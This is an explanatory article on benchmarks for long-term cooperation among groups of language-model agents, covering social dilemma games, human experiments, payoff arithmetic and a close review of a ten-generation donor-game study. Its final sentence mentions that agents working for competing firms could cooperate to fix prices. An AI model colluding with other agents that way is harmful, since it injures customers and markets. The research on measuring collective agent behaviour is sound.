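# Benchmarks for Long-Term Emergent Behaviour in Systems of Language-Model Agents

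## What these benchmarks measure, and why tests of single models miss it

A benchmark for long-term emergent behaviour measures how a group of AI agents behaves when its members interact for a long time. It usually tests whether agents that start out cooperating still cooperate fifty rounds, ten generations or two weeks later. They may stop cooperating even if each agent did well in every test it took alone.

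An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, keeps its records and carries out its decisions. The model is called the agent's base model, and a thousand agents can run on the same one. Several agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system. Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from their interaction and that nobody specified in any agent's instructions. In the naming game, for instance, agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a common word. Van Duijn and colleagues report that populations of LLM agents reach a shared convention this way without central coordination, and that a population can develop a strong collective bias even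 when each agent appears unbiased if examined alone.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share an online service that limits how many requests it handles. Each assistant can use the service aggressively for its own user or hold back to keep it available. If too many use it aggressively, the service throttles requests and everybody waits. The assistants are anonymous to one another, cannot negotiate, and act too quickly for users to approve each decision. This example is an illustration, but agents already share infrastructure like this. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) cites hundreds of coding agents working on a single codebase for weeks, and agents that lock a shared resource for too long or kill another program's work to free up a resource.

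The shared service is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, even though all do better if all cooperate. An agent cooperates when it gives up some of its own gain for mutual benefit, here by sending fewer requests, and defects when it declines to do so. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adopts an exact definition for two players from earlier work. Each player receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the other player receives S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to defect: greed (T > R) or fear that the other player will defect (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs such as R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, has both motives. This definition is a little wider than the everyday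 one, since it includes games in which fear is the only motive.

Three units of time recur in these experiments. A round is one set of simultaneous decisions, such as every assistant choosing how heavily to use the service in the next minute. A generation is one full game of many rounds, after which the experimenter replaces some of the agents, much as users drop an assistant that serves them badly. A run is one simulation from start to finish.

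### What a test of one model leaves out

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, observed that safety evaluations at the time mainly tested single exchanges between one model and one person. Such tests can show whether a model is polite, accurate or willing to share, but they miss problems like a throttled service, because one assistant doesn't overload a service on its own. The harm depends on the agents' combined load, which depends on how each agent reacts to what the others have done.

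Those reactions can also compound. Suppose an agent contributes 95 per cent of whatever it saw the others contribute in the previous round. One test against a generous partner would show it to be almost perfectly cooperative. But in a group made up entirely of such agents, contributions fall to 36 per cent of their starting level after 20 rounds and to about 8 per cent after 50. The single test is accurate, but it misses this decline because it covers only one round.

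An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns in which all agents shared a base model and one town that combined several models. Agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town. They conclude that an agent's alignment is partly a function of the population around it. The comparison rests on one town of each kind, so chance may account for some of the difference, but a test of a single agent could not have detected the effect. Behaviour can depend on memory too. Kumar and colleagues studied coding agents that had to negotiate for time on a single machine. The agents developed standing agreements about who goes first, and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier deal. These agreements depended on memory that carried over from one task to the next, so a test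 that wipes the memory after each task would miss them.

Measurements of single agents can still be useful. In principle, a tester could record how one agent responds to every situation that a group might produce, then compute the group's behaviour from those responses. But this would amount to simulating the group, and it would take far more than one conversation.

### Three meanings of "long-term"

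Researchers use "long-term" for three rather different things.

"Long-term" can mean many rounds among the same agents. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game in which they contributed to a common fund. With some base models, cooperation declined gradually. Behaviour changes here because each agent reacts to the record of play as the harness presents it.

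"Long-term" can also mean over many generations, with new agents replacing old ones. In the donor-game study by Vallinder and Hughes, each game was short, but the study ran for ten generations, and new agents read the strategies of the most successful old ones. In such a setup, the population's behaviour can change through selection (which agents survive) and transmission (what newcomers make of the strategies they inherit), even if no agent changes its behaviour within a game. Vallinder and Hughes offer the generations as an idealised picture of companies releasing new models and users switching to them.

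"Long-term" can also mean days of continuous operation, during which agents accumulate memories and the outside world affects the simulation. Akkil and colleagues ran their simulated towns for 15 days of real time. By their count, one of the two best-known earlier simulations covered one to seven simulated days, and the other ran for four hours of real time.

A result about one of these horizons does not carry over to another. A group might keep cooperating through 15 rounds and still lose cooperation over ten generations, because defectors earn slightly more in each game and newcomers copy them. Running time is also a poor guide to the period a benchmark represents, since ten generations can represent years of model releases, while 15 days of operation represent only 15 days.

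### From trained agents to language models

Researchers studied how cooperation rises and falls in artificial populations decades before LLMs. In the agent-based models of the 1980s and 1990s, agents followed hand-written rules, and an influential early result showed that cooperation could emerge among self-interested agents. Leibo and colleagues replaced the rules with learning. They objected that the classic games treat cooperation as a single move, when in life it is a property of a policy, or how an agent behaves over time, so they introduced "sequential social dilemmas". In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. After 40 million training steps, agents had learned to fire often in worlds with few apples and less often in worlds with plenty. Akkil and colleagues name these dilemmas, and the 2021 environment suite Melting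 Pot, as forerunners of today's work with language models. *SocialJax* (2025) is a more recent suite of sequential social dilemmas, built for efficient testing of trained agents.

Language models made it possible to simulate populations of agents with written personalities and memories. In 2023, a simulated town called Smallville housed 25 such agents. After a user prompted the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread the invitations and turned up. Other projects used far more agents. Project Sid put as many as 1,000 into Minecraft, and the social-media simulator OASIS supports up to a million, though it does not query a model for every action. Such simulations are detailed, but they are expensive to run and their results are hard to reduce to a score. Van Duijn and colleagues warn their students that even a variant of Smallville with three active agents is a computational challenge.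 In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes instead used one simple game with a single number as its outcome, which cost between $0.09 and $10.21 per run depending on the model. They proposed that such experiments could become a new class of inexpensive benchmarks for long-term behaviour in groups of LLM agents.

### The human precedent

Erosion of cooperation, meaning a decline over rounds or generations, is worth testing for because groups of people show it. The standard experiment is the public goods game. In the version used in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), four people receive 20 units each and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed unit yields 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who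 gave it. Each person ends the round with 32 units if everyone gives everything, compared with 20 if nobody gives anything.

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) pooled 237 such games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49 per cent of the endowment on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. But cooperation "rarely disappears altogether", as Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) write in *The stability of conditional cooperation*.

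Researchers disagree about why contributions decline. Some think most people are willing to give if others do, and give less when they meet free riders. Others think many people misunderstand the game at first and learn from their earnings that giving does not pay. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested these explanations by varying what 616 participants saw between rounds. When participants saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent over nine rounds. When they saw only what others had contributed, contributions fell from 47 to 29 per cent. This favours the learning explanation, at least for this game in a laboratory. Because both explanations predict a decline, benchmark designers cannot identify the cause from the decline alone.

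In a laboratory experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 20 to 30 games per person, people defected slightly earlier as they gained experience, and the researchers expected cooperation to unravel completely in the end. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a later, longer experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Cooperation unravelled for about a week and then stabilized, so a single afternoon in the laboratory would have shown only the decline. Roughly 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this cost them money.

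Cooperation can also recover and fall again. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports a 40-round public goods experiment. In groups with no means of punishment or disapproval, contributions fell, unexpectedly rose about halfway through, and fell again. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) describes a related pattern outside the laboratory, in 1,589 borrower groups in Sierra Leone followed for up to five years. The members of each group were jointly liable for its loan, so each was tempted to let the others pay. Payment rates fell over the course of a loan, jumped when a new loan began and staff reminded the group of its duties, and then fell faster than before. Sabin and colleagues reject learning as the explanation here and point to fading effort; borrowers said they had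 become "relaxed" or "tired of paying".

The human studies show that a short observation of a long process can be badly misleading, in either direction. LLM agents may not behave like students in Lausanne or borrowers in Sierra Leone, since they do not get tired and have been trained on a vast amount of text about these games.

### Slow effects on a limited budget

The obvious remedy is to run the simulation for longer, but this is expensive. If each agent queries its base model for every decision, a single run with 100 agents playing 1,000 rounds needs 100,000 queries.

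One run is not enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Two runs with identical settings begin with different strategies, and later agents respond to what the first ones did. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a small variation in a single agent can change the course of an entire open-ended simulation. Vallinder and Hughes ran each of their models five times and found that runs of the same model ended with very different results. Ten runs of the 100-agent simulation, plus ten more for a comparison condition, would take two million queries. Money spent on longer runs can't be spent on repeating them, and a cheap benchmark has to find a way around that, which leads to four requirements.

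1. The outcome must magnify small changes in behaviour, so that a slight loss of generosity in each round becomes a large difference in the final score.
2. The test must compress time, for instance by having a model write down its strategy once, as Willis and colleagues do, so that an ordinary program can play out the rounds without further queries.
3. There must be a control that separates the effect of interaction and selection from habits the base model brings along, since agents that converge on a norm may merely be repeating one from their training data.
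4. The experimenter needs enough repeated runs to tell a property of the model from the luck of one opening.

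## The game: rules and payoffs that make lost cooperation visible

The choice of game mostly determines how strongly small changes in behaviour affect the outcome. The same drop in cooperation can barely change the score in one game and wipe it out in another. Four games recur in this research. Vallinder and Hughes chose the donor game, in which agents decide whether to help strangers after seeing some of each stranger's past behaviour. Willis and colleagues chose three games for larger groups.

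| Game | What an agent decides | Payoff | What the game tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor game | How much to give a stranger | The donor loses the gift, and the recipient gains twice as much | Whether reputation can sustain help between strangers |
| Public goods game | Whether to pay into a common fund | n_c·k/n, plus 1 for a defector | Whether agents contribute when free-riding always pays more |
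| Collective risk dilemma | Whether to help avert a disaster | k if at least m agents contribute, plus 1 for a defector | Whether enough agents contribute to reach a threshold |
| Common pool resource | Whether to harvest lightly or heavily | S/2n for a cooperator, S/n for a defector | Whether agents leave enough for the stock to regrow |

Here n is the number of agents, n_c is the number who cooperate in that round, and S is the stock at the start of the round. The letter k stands for the factor that multiplies contributions in the public goods game, and for the benefit of averting the disaster in the collective risk dilemma.

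### Compounding in the donor game

In the textbook donor game, a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. Vallinder and Hughes let donors choose the size of the gift. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds every agent is either a donor or a recipient. The donor gives up some of its units, and the recipient gets twice that number. Both then switch roles and get new partners for the next round. Giving makes the group richer, but in any one round a donor keeps more by giving less.

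Suppose that every donor gives the same share p of its holdings. Let D be what each donor holds at the start of a round, and R what each recipient holds. After the gift, the donor has (1 − p)D and the recipient has R + 2pD. Because roles alternate, the next round's donors hold R + 2pD and the next round's recipients hold (1 − p)D. If everyone gives half, donors and recipients start with 10 and 10, go into the second round with 20 and 5, and go into the third with 25 and 10. Repeating the step 12 times gives these averages:

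| Share given | Average holdings after 1 round | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 394 |
| 60% | 13 | 931 |
| 100% | 15 | 30,720 |

After one round, a group that gives 60 per cent is only 4 per cent richer than a group that gives half, but after 12 rounds it is more than twice as rich. The gap widens because each gift is a share of holdings that earlier gifts have enlarged. After the first few rounds, holdings grow by a nearly constant factor per round, p + √(p² − p + 1), where p is the share given. This factor is about 1.37 when everyone gives half and 1.47 when everyone gives 60 per cent.

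Compounding magnifies luck just as much. Suppose two runs of the same model settle on giving 48 and 52 per cent. Their final averages are 333 and 467, a 40 per cent difference that is due to chance, not the model. The scale is also very uneven, since a group that gives 60 per cent reaches only 3 per cent of the maximum. One very generous run can therefore dominate an average over several runs.

Alternating roles also make final scores depend on the order of turns. If every agent gives half, those who received in the last round finish with 577 units and those who donated finish with 211. An experimenter who kept the richest half would therefore be selecting on turn order. Vallinder and Hughes avoid this by running each generation's game twice, so that every agent is the recipient in the last round once, and selecting on the average of the two scores.

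### Contributions, thresholds and shared stocks

In the public goods game, the group's total payoff falls in proportion to the number of lost contributions. Willis and colleagues set the multiplier k to 2, so a group of four earns 2 units each if all contribute and 1 unit each if nobody does. A lone defector among three contributors earns 2.5 while the others earn 1.5. An agent that contributes in a group of n gives up 1 unit and gets back k/n, so the gain from defecting is 1 − k/n, or half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Each contribution adds 1 unit to the group's total. If the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is the share of agents who contribute, and a fall from 95 to 90 per cent moves it from 0.95 to 0.90. The score is easy to interpret, but a slow decline in cooperation changes it only slightly until many rounds have passed.

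In the collective risk dilemma, the total payoff can rise while cooperation declines, so a tester who watched only the total would miss the decline until the payoff collapsed. Willis and colleagues set the threshold m at half the group and the benefit k at 2. In a group of 64, the total payoff per round is 128 if everyone contributes. As agents stop contributing, the total rises, because they keep their unit and the group still averts the disaster. It peaks at 160 with exactly 32 contributors and drops to 33 if one more agent stops. While there are more than 32 contributors, each of them gains by quitting, so self-interest pushes the number down towards 32. At 32, a contributor who quits is worse off, but a single mistake is enough to cause the disaster.

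*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the disaster is uncertain. Six players get 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units between them. If they fall short, they all lose their remaining units with probability p. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = ½, so the group does better by raising the money only when p is above ½. But at any risk short of certainty, everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own strategy, because no single player can raise 120 units. A group may therefore fail because its members don't expect one another to contribute, rather than because they are greedy.

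In the common pool resource game, defection does damage that carries over into later rounds. A cooperator harvests half of its equal share of the stock and a defector harvests all of it. If a share x of the agents cooperate, the fraction of the stock left after the harvest is x/2. That remainder then regrows, fastest in proportion when it is small. Writing s for the stock as a fraction of capacity, the equations in Willis and colleagues reduce to

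s′ = 1.5xs − 0.5x²s²

where s′ is the stock at the start of the next round. When everyone cooperates, a full stock stays full. When half cooperate, it falls from 1 to 0.63, then to 0.42 and 0.29.

A short test of this game can rank the wrong group higher. In the first round, the half-cooperating group harvests 75 per cent of capacity, compared with 50 per cent for a fully cooperative group. The half-cooperating group's total is still slightly higher after three rounds. Over 20 rounds, however, it harvests only 2.3 times capacity, while the cooperative group harvests 10 times capacity.

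The equation also has a tipping point when two thirds of the agents cooperate. When the stock is nearly empty, the s² term is negligible, so each round multiplies the stock by about 1.5x. The stock recovers if 1.5x is greater than 1, which requires x to be above two thirds. It then settles at (3x − 2)/x² of capacity. Below the tipping point, the stock dwindles towards zero, and a stock of exactly zero never recovers.

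Near the tipping point, the two outcomes are hard to tell apart. In a group of 20 agents, 14 cooperators sustain the stock at about 20 per cent of capacity, while 13 cannot sustain it at all. Both stocks fall at first, to 50 per cent with 14 cooperators and 40 per cent with 13 after five rounds, and to 28 and 13 per cent after 20 rounds. With 13 cooperators, the decline eventually slows to about 2.5 per cent per round, which random variation in the agents' choices could easily mask. A tester who stopped after five rounds would have little reason to think that only one group was viable.

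Some designs remove this slow phase. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the pool has an explicit collapse threshold, and a stock that falls below it stays depleted. This gives a clear outcome within a few rounds, but testing whether agents notice gradual decline requires the slow phase.

### How reputation can sustain giving

In the three group games, Willis and colleagues show agents only how many others cooperated, so no agent can build a reputation. In the donor game, agents can. A donor can't expect a stranger to repay a gift, but other agents may treat the donor better for having given it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in contrast to direct reciprocity, where the same two individuals repay each other.

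*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models indirect reciprocity by giving each player an image score that rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. Players who use image scoring help only those whose score is high enough. If nearly everyone does this, a donor who refuses saves the cost c, but the next time it needs help, its partner knows about the refusal with probability q and then withholds a benefit b. The donor therefore loses qb on average by refusing, and helping gives a higher payoff only if qb > c. The game must also last long enough for the lost benefits to add up. In a simplified version of the model, the average number of rounds has to exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c).

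Gifts in the donor game are doubled, so b = 2c and q must be greater than one half. If donors always know the recipient's last action, the limit is three rounds, but it rises to 11 if they know it 60 per cent of the time. These figures are only a guide to the game that Vallinder and Hughes used, because the theory assumes that help has a fixed size and that the game ends at random. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition, γq > c/b, for agents that learn from experience, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one.

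Larger populations make reputations harder to know. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, when about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of a population of 20 but only 18 per cent of a population of 100.

Even when qb > c, image scoring is vulnerable to players who help everyone, including defectors. These players are second-order free riders because they cooperate but leave others to punish defectors. While no defectors are around, they earn exactly as much as players who discriminate, so selection doesn't remove them and they can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, cooperation and defection followed each other in endless cycles. This is a reason to run a donor game over many generations, since a population of unconditional helpers cooperates fully until a defector appears.

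Image scoring also penalises players who punish defectors. A donor who refuses to help a known defector loses a point, just as it would for refusing a generous player. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that, in later models, image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once players make errors, such as failing to help when they meant to.

The remedy is to judge donors by whom they refused as well as whether they refused. Under a norm of justified punishment, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps its good reputation. Assuming every reputation is either good or bad, *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) counts 256 ways to judge an action from what the donor did and both players' reputations, and 16 rules for when to help. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight, known as the "leading eight", make cooperation stable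 against players who follow any other rule for helping. Vallinder and Hughes note that all eight include justified punishment.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared four well-known norms in a simulated population of 100, with b five times c. All four call it good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one. They differ only over bad recipients:

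| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The two norms that excuse justified punishment do best in this simulation, but it assumes that all players agree on each player's reputation. When players formed private opinions of one another, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, because players punished one another over disagreements. Image scoring sustained more cooperation. Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge examples of helping and refusing. Nearly all the models agreed on how to judge actions toward good recipients, but they disagreed about actions toward bad ones. A model's score in a donor game may therefore depend partly on which norm it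 learned in training.

In the basic game, agents can punish only by giving less, which saves the punisher money. Vallinder and Hughes added a version with costly punishment, where a donor can spend x units to take 2x units from the recipient. Spending 5 units removes 10 from the recipient, so the group loses 15. Early punishment is especially expensive because, in a group that gives half, a unit destroyed in the first round would have grown about thirtyfold by the end. Agents are also more tempted to leave this kind of punishment to someone else. Experiments with people have found that the option can support cooperation, but a group that overuses it can end up poorer than one that never had it.

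### Rules that exclude other explanations

Giving in the donor game counts as evidence of indirect reciprocity only if the rules exclude other reasons to give, such as direct repayment. With 12 agents playing 12 rounds, some pairs must meet again with their roles reversed, although Vallinder and Hughes state that no agent ever meets a previous partner again. Each agent has only 11 possible partners, and strict alternation of roles reduces that to six, since two agents who donate in the same rounds can never meet. The repeat meetings probably matter little, because the prompt for each donation doesn't list the donor's own earlier dealings with the recipient, and a donor that can't see who helped it can hardly repay them.

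The experimenters also hide the number of rounds. If agents know which round is last, a self-interested donor has no reason to give in that round, because no one can reward the gift. A gift in the second-to-last round can't change what happens in the last, so the donor has no reason to give then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that constant defection is the only outcome consistent with this reasoning in a donor game of known length.

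Some models react to a known ending. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models that their games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. If a benchmark announced the last round, its score would combine this endgame effect with any slower decline in cooperation. Even a model that shows no sign of reasoning backwards from the end may respond to the announcement. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), one such model, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when another round was only probable than when the number of rounds was fixed.

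Zhu and colleagues nevertheless class Vallinder and Hughes's donor game as a finite game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The experimenter knows when the game will end, but the agents don't, and conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know the length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the same mistake in its own first version, which applied the theory for games with a known ending to a 15-round game whose players were never told the length. The agents in the donor game could still guess when it will end, since they see the round number and know that there is a final round.

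Each donor also sees only a limited record of past behaviour, a chain of at most three gifts, because Vallinder and Hughes found informally that their models couldn't make use of a full history. A donor might learn that A gave 10 per cent to B in the last round, that B had given nothing to C in the round before, and that C had earlier given half to D. The first link alone makes A look mean, but the second suggests that A may have been punishing B. Such a chain gives agents roughly the least information they would need to develop a norm of justified punishment. But a short record has a drawback, because *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) finds that when reputations fade, free riders become harder to identify and cooperation becomes harder to maintain.

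Finally, agents may give out of habit, whatever the incentives. A benchmark can detect this by including a condition in which giving can't benefit the giver. Huynh and colleagues set the risk of disaster to zero, so that every contribution was a pure loss, and four of the five models they tested contributed anyway. Most of them gave less once the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered. Zhu and colleagues ran a donor game in which only the recipient could see what a donor did. Six of eight models never gave, but GPT-4o mini still gave 36 per cent of the time. When recipients could post public messages about donors, its rate rose to 99 per cent, and that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from zero to 98 per cent.

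## The donor-game experiment over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes turned the donor game into a test of long-term behaviour by running it for ten generations and letting the newcomers in each generation read the survivors' strategies. The study's ranking of its three models is out of date because they are from 2024, but researchers still borrow from its design or dispute it.

### One run, step by step

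Every agent in a run uses the same base model. The run goes as follows:

1. Twelve agents read the rules, and each writes a strategy in one sentence.
2. They play 12 rounds. In each round, six agents donate and six receive.
3. They play the whole game again with the roles swapped, starting from 10 units and an empty record.
4. The program averages each agent's two final scores, keeps the best six agents and discards the rest.
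5. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write strategies of their own.
6. The survivors and newcomers play, and the cycle repeats until ten generations have played.

The program uses three prompts. The system prompt states the rules, gives each agent the goal of holding as many units as possible after the final round, and says that the better-performing half of the agents will survive. The strategy prompt asks an agent to think step by step and then state its strategy. From the second generation on, this prompt also presents the survivors' strategies as advice and asks each new agent to modify it.

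The donation prompt restates the donor's strategy and gives the round, the generation, both agents' holdings and the record of up to three earlier gifts. The donor reasons briefly and then states how many units it will give.

Because the record of earlier gifts includes only the recipient's latest gift, an agent that refuses one partner and is generous to the next looks generous again two rounds later.

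Survival in step 4 depends on how rich an agent is relative to the others in its group. The top six of the 12 survive whether the group averages 15 units or 5,000. A gift therefore lowers the donor's chance of surviving, because the donor loses the units and a rival gains twice as many. Generosity can spread by selection only if generous agents get enough back to finish in the top half. In Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview from January 2025, Vallinder suggested testing a version in which whole groups compete, so that the more cooperative groups do better.

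### About 1,500 model calls

Each generation plays two games with 144 donation decisions in total, so a run of ten generations needs 1,440 calls for donations. It needs another 66 for writing strategies, because twelve agents write them in the first generation and six in each of the nine that follow. Vallinder and Hughes report that one run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even Claude cost less than a cent per call, and the 15 runs in the main comparison cost about $86. At Claude's price per call, a simulation in which 100 agents each make one decision per round for 1,000 rounds would need 100,000 calls and cost nearly $700.

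The calls are cheap because the prompts stay short. An agent has no growing memory, and everything that passes from one generation to the next has to fit into six one-sentence strategies, so a tenth-generation donor reads little more than a first-generation donor. This also means that the experiment can't show effects that depend on long memories, such as a grudge against a particular agent.

### Three models, three trends

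| Base model | Average holdings over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several rises followed by crashes | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs | −1.65% |

The models also differed in how rich their groups became. Claude's successful runs reached thousands of units per agent, while Gemini's stayed in the hundreds at best and GPT-4o's in the tens. The models differed much less in donations than in final holdings, since a group that gave 20 per cent in every round would finish with an average of 37 units, one that gave 40 per cent with 172, and one that gave 75 per cent with about 3,500. GPT-4o's decline was consistent across runs but small in absolute terms, because its agents gave little from the beginning.

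The donation trends in the table come only from each model's best run, the one with the highest holdings in the tenth generation, so they are not typical values. If 4.35 per cent is a relative change, which fits the final scores better than percentage points would, a donation of 50 per cent grows to about 73 per cent over nine changes of generation. Donations did not grow like this in Claude's two failed runs.

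Vallinder and Hughes nevertheless conclude that Claude "reliably" generates cooperative communities, which is hard to reconcile with two failures in five runs. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in the three successful runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population inevitably ends up in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

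A difference of three percentage points is too small to separate the runs within one generation. A group that gave 47 per cent throughout would finish with about 300 units, and a group that gave 50 per cent with 394. If the threshold is real, the runs must separate mainly as strategies pass between generations. But the evidence for a threshold is weak, because there is a one in ten chance that the two least generous of five runs would be the two that failed even if early generosity had no effect. The supplement charts ten more Claude runs at the same settings, but the paper gives first-generation donations only for the original five. An experimenter could test for a threshold by choosing the opening strategies instead of having the model generate them.

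Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the rise in Claude's donations. First, Claude's agents started out generous, though not much more so than Gemini's. Second, generous agents may have been more likely to survive. Survivors had given more than discarded agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call this effect weak. Third, Claude may tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. Their design can't rule out this mutation bias, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to address it.

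### What the agents wrote

Donations could rise or fall within a game depending on the agents' strategies. Under one of Claude's first-generation strategies, an agent first donates 40 per cent, then donates the average of the donations in the record, but never less than 10 per cent or more than 70 per cent. If all 12 agents followed this strategy, every donation would stay at 40 per cent.

A tenth-generation Claude strategy starts by giving 62 per cent of the donor's holdings. After that, it gives a weighted average of the recorded gifts plus 19 per cent, up to a cap of 89 per cent. If everyone followed this rule, each gift would raise the next, and the group would reach the cap within about four rounds. Average final holdings would be around 8,000 units or more.

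The same strategy punishes agents that give little. A recipient that gave nothing in the previous round gets 25 per cent of the donor's holdings instead of 89 per cent. In a group at the cap, an agent that refused to give would keep 89 per cent of its holdings but lose more than twice that in the next round, when its new partner gave it less. Free-riding would therefore be unprofitable in a population that followed this rule, which is how indirect reciprocity is supposed to work.

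GPT-4o's strategies, by contrast, became less generous. One from the first generation starts by giving 20 per cent. One from the tenth starts at 6 per cent, raises the gift if anyone in the record gave more than 50 per cent, and lowers it if anyone gave less than 25 per cent, with a minimum of 6 per cent. If everyone in a group followed this rule, no one would ever give enough to trigger an increase, so all gifts would stay at the minimum and agents would finish with about 14 units each.

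Gemini's printed strategies contain hardly any numbers. One from the tenth generation includes a "dynamic forgiveness factor" but doesn't specify how this affects the size of a gift.

All three models' strategies became more complex over the generations, Claude's most of all. Vallinder and Hughes take this increasing complexity as a sign of cultural evolution. But longer strategies are not necessarily better, because some of the added clauses do nothing. One Claude strategy changes direction after round 15, but the game has only 12 rounds. Another adds a bonus in the final 14 per cent of rounds, although agents don't know when the game will end.

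### Shorter records, other multipliers and costly punishment

When donors saw only the recipient's last gift instead of a chain of three, Claude's cooperation rose less and Gemini's weak improvement disappeared. This could mean that agents used the longer chain to tell justified punishment from selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes also note that the two extra gifts may simply give a donor a better idea of how generous the population is.

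The simpler explanation looks more likely. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes described preliminary tests in which Claude punished agents about equally whether they had refused a defector or had simply defected. Claude's tenth-generation strategy even reverses the norm of justified punishment. Under that norm, a recipient that gave only 30 per cent in the last round would be more excusable if its partner had been stingy. But the strategy averages the recipient's gift with its partner's, so the recipient gets less if its partner was stingy and more if its partner was generous.

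Changing the multiplier made less difference. When Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2, cooperation still increased for Claude, changed little for Gemini and decreased for GPT-4o. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of multiplier.

The results with costly punishment are harder to interpret. When donors had this option, more of Claude's runs improved substantially, Gemini's holdings fell sharply and GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, or about 200 times per run, compared with 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o's agents. This explains Gemini's drop, since the group loses three units for every unit spent on punishment.

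Claude's agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, roughly once per run. Vallinder and Hughes credit Claude with using the punishment mechanism, but so few punishments can hardly have raised holdings by themselves. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise them, since the prompt warns agents that others may punish them too. Alternatively, the improvement may be luck, because Claude's runs varied so much without punishment.

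### The limits that the authors state

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge several limits of their experiment. Real models don't arrive in distinct generations, and real populations will probably mix agents from different companies. They tested a single game, and models may behave differently in other social dilemmas, partly because some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. They also didn't search widely for better prompts. Given these limits, they conclude only that the experiment refutes the claim that language models are universally capable of evolving human-like cooperation. They add that cooperation isn't always desirable, since agents working for competing firms could cooperate to fix prices.

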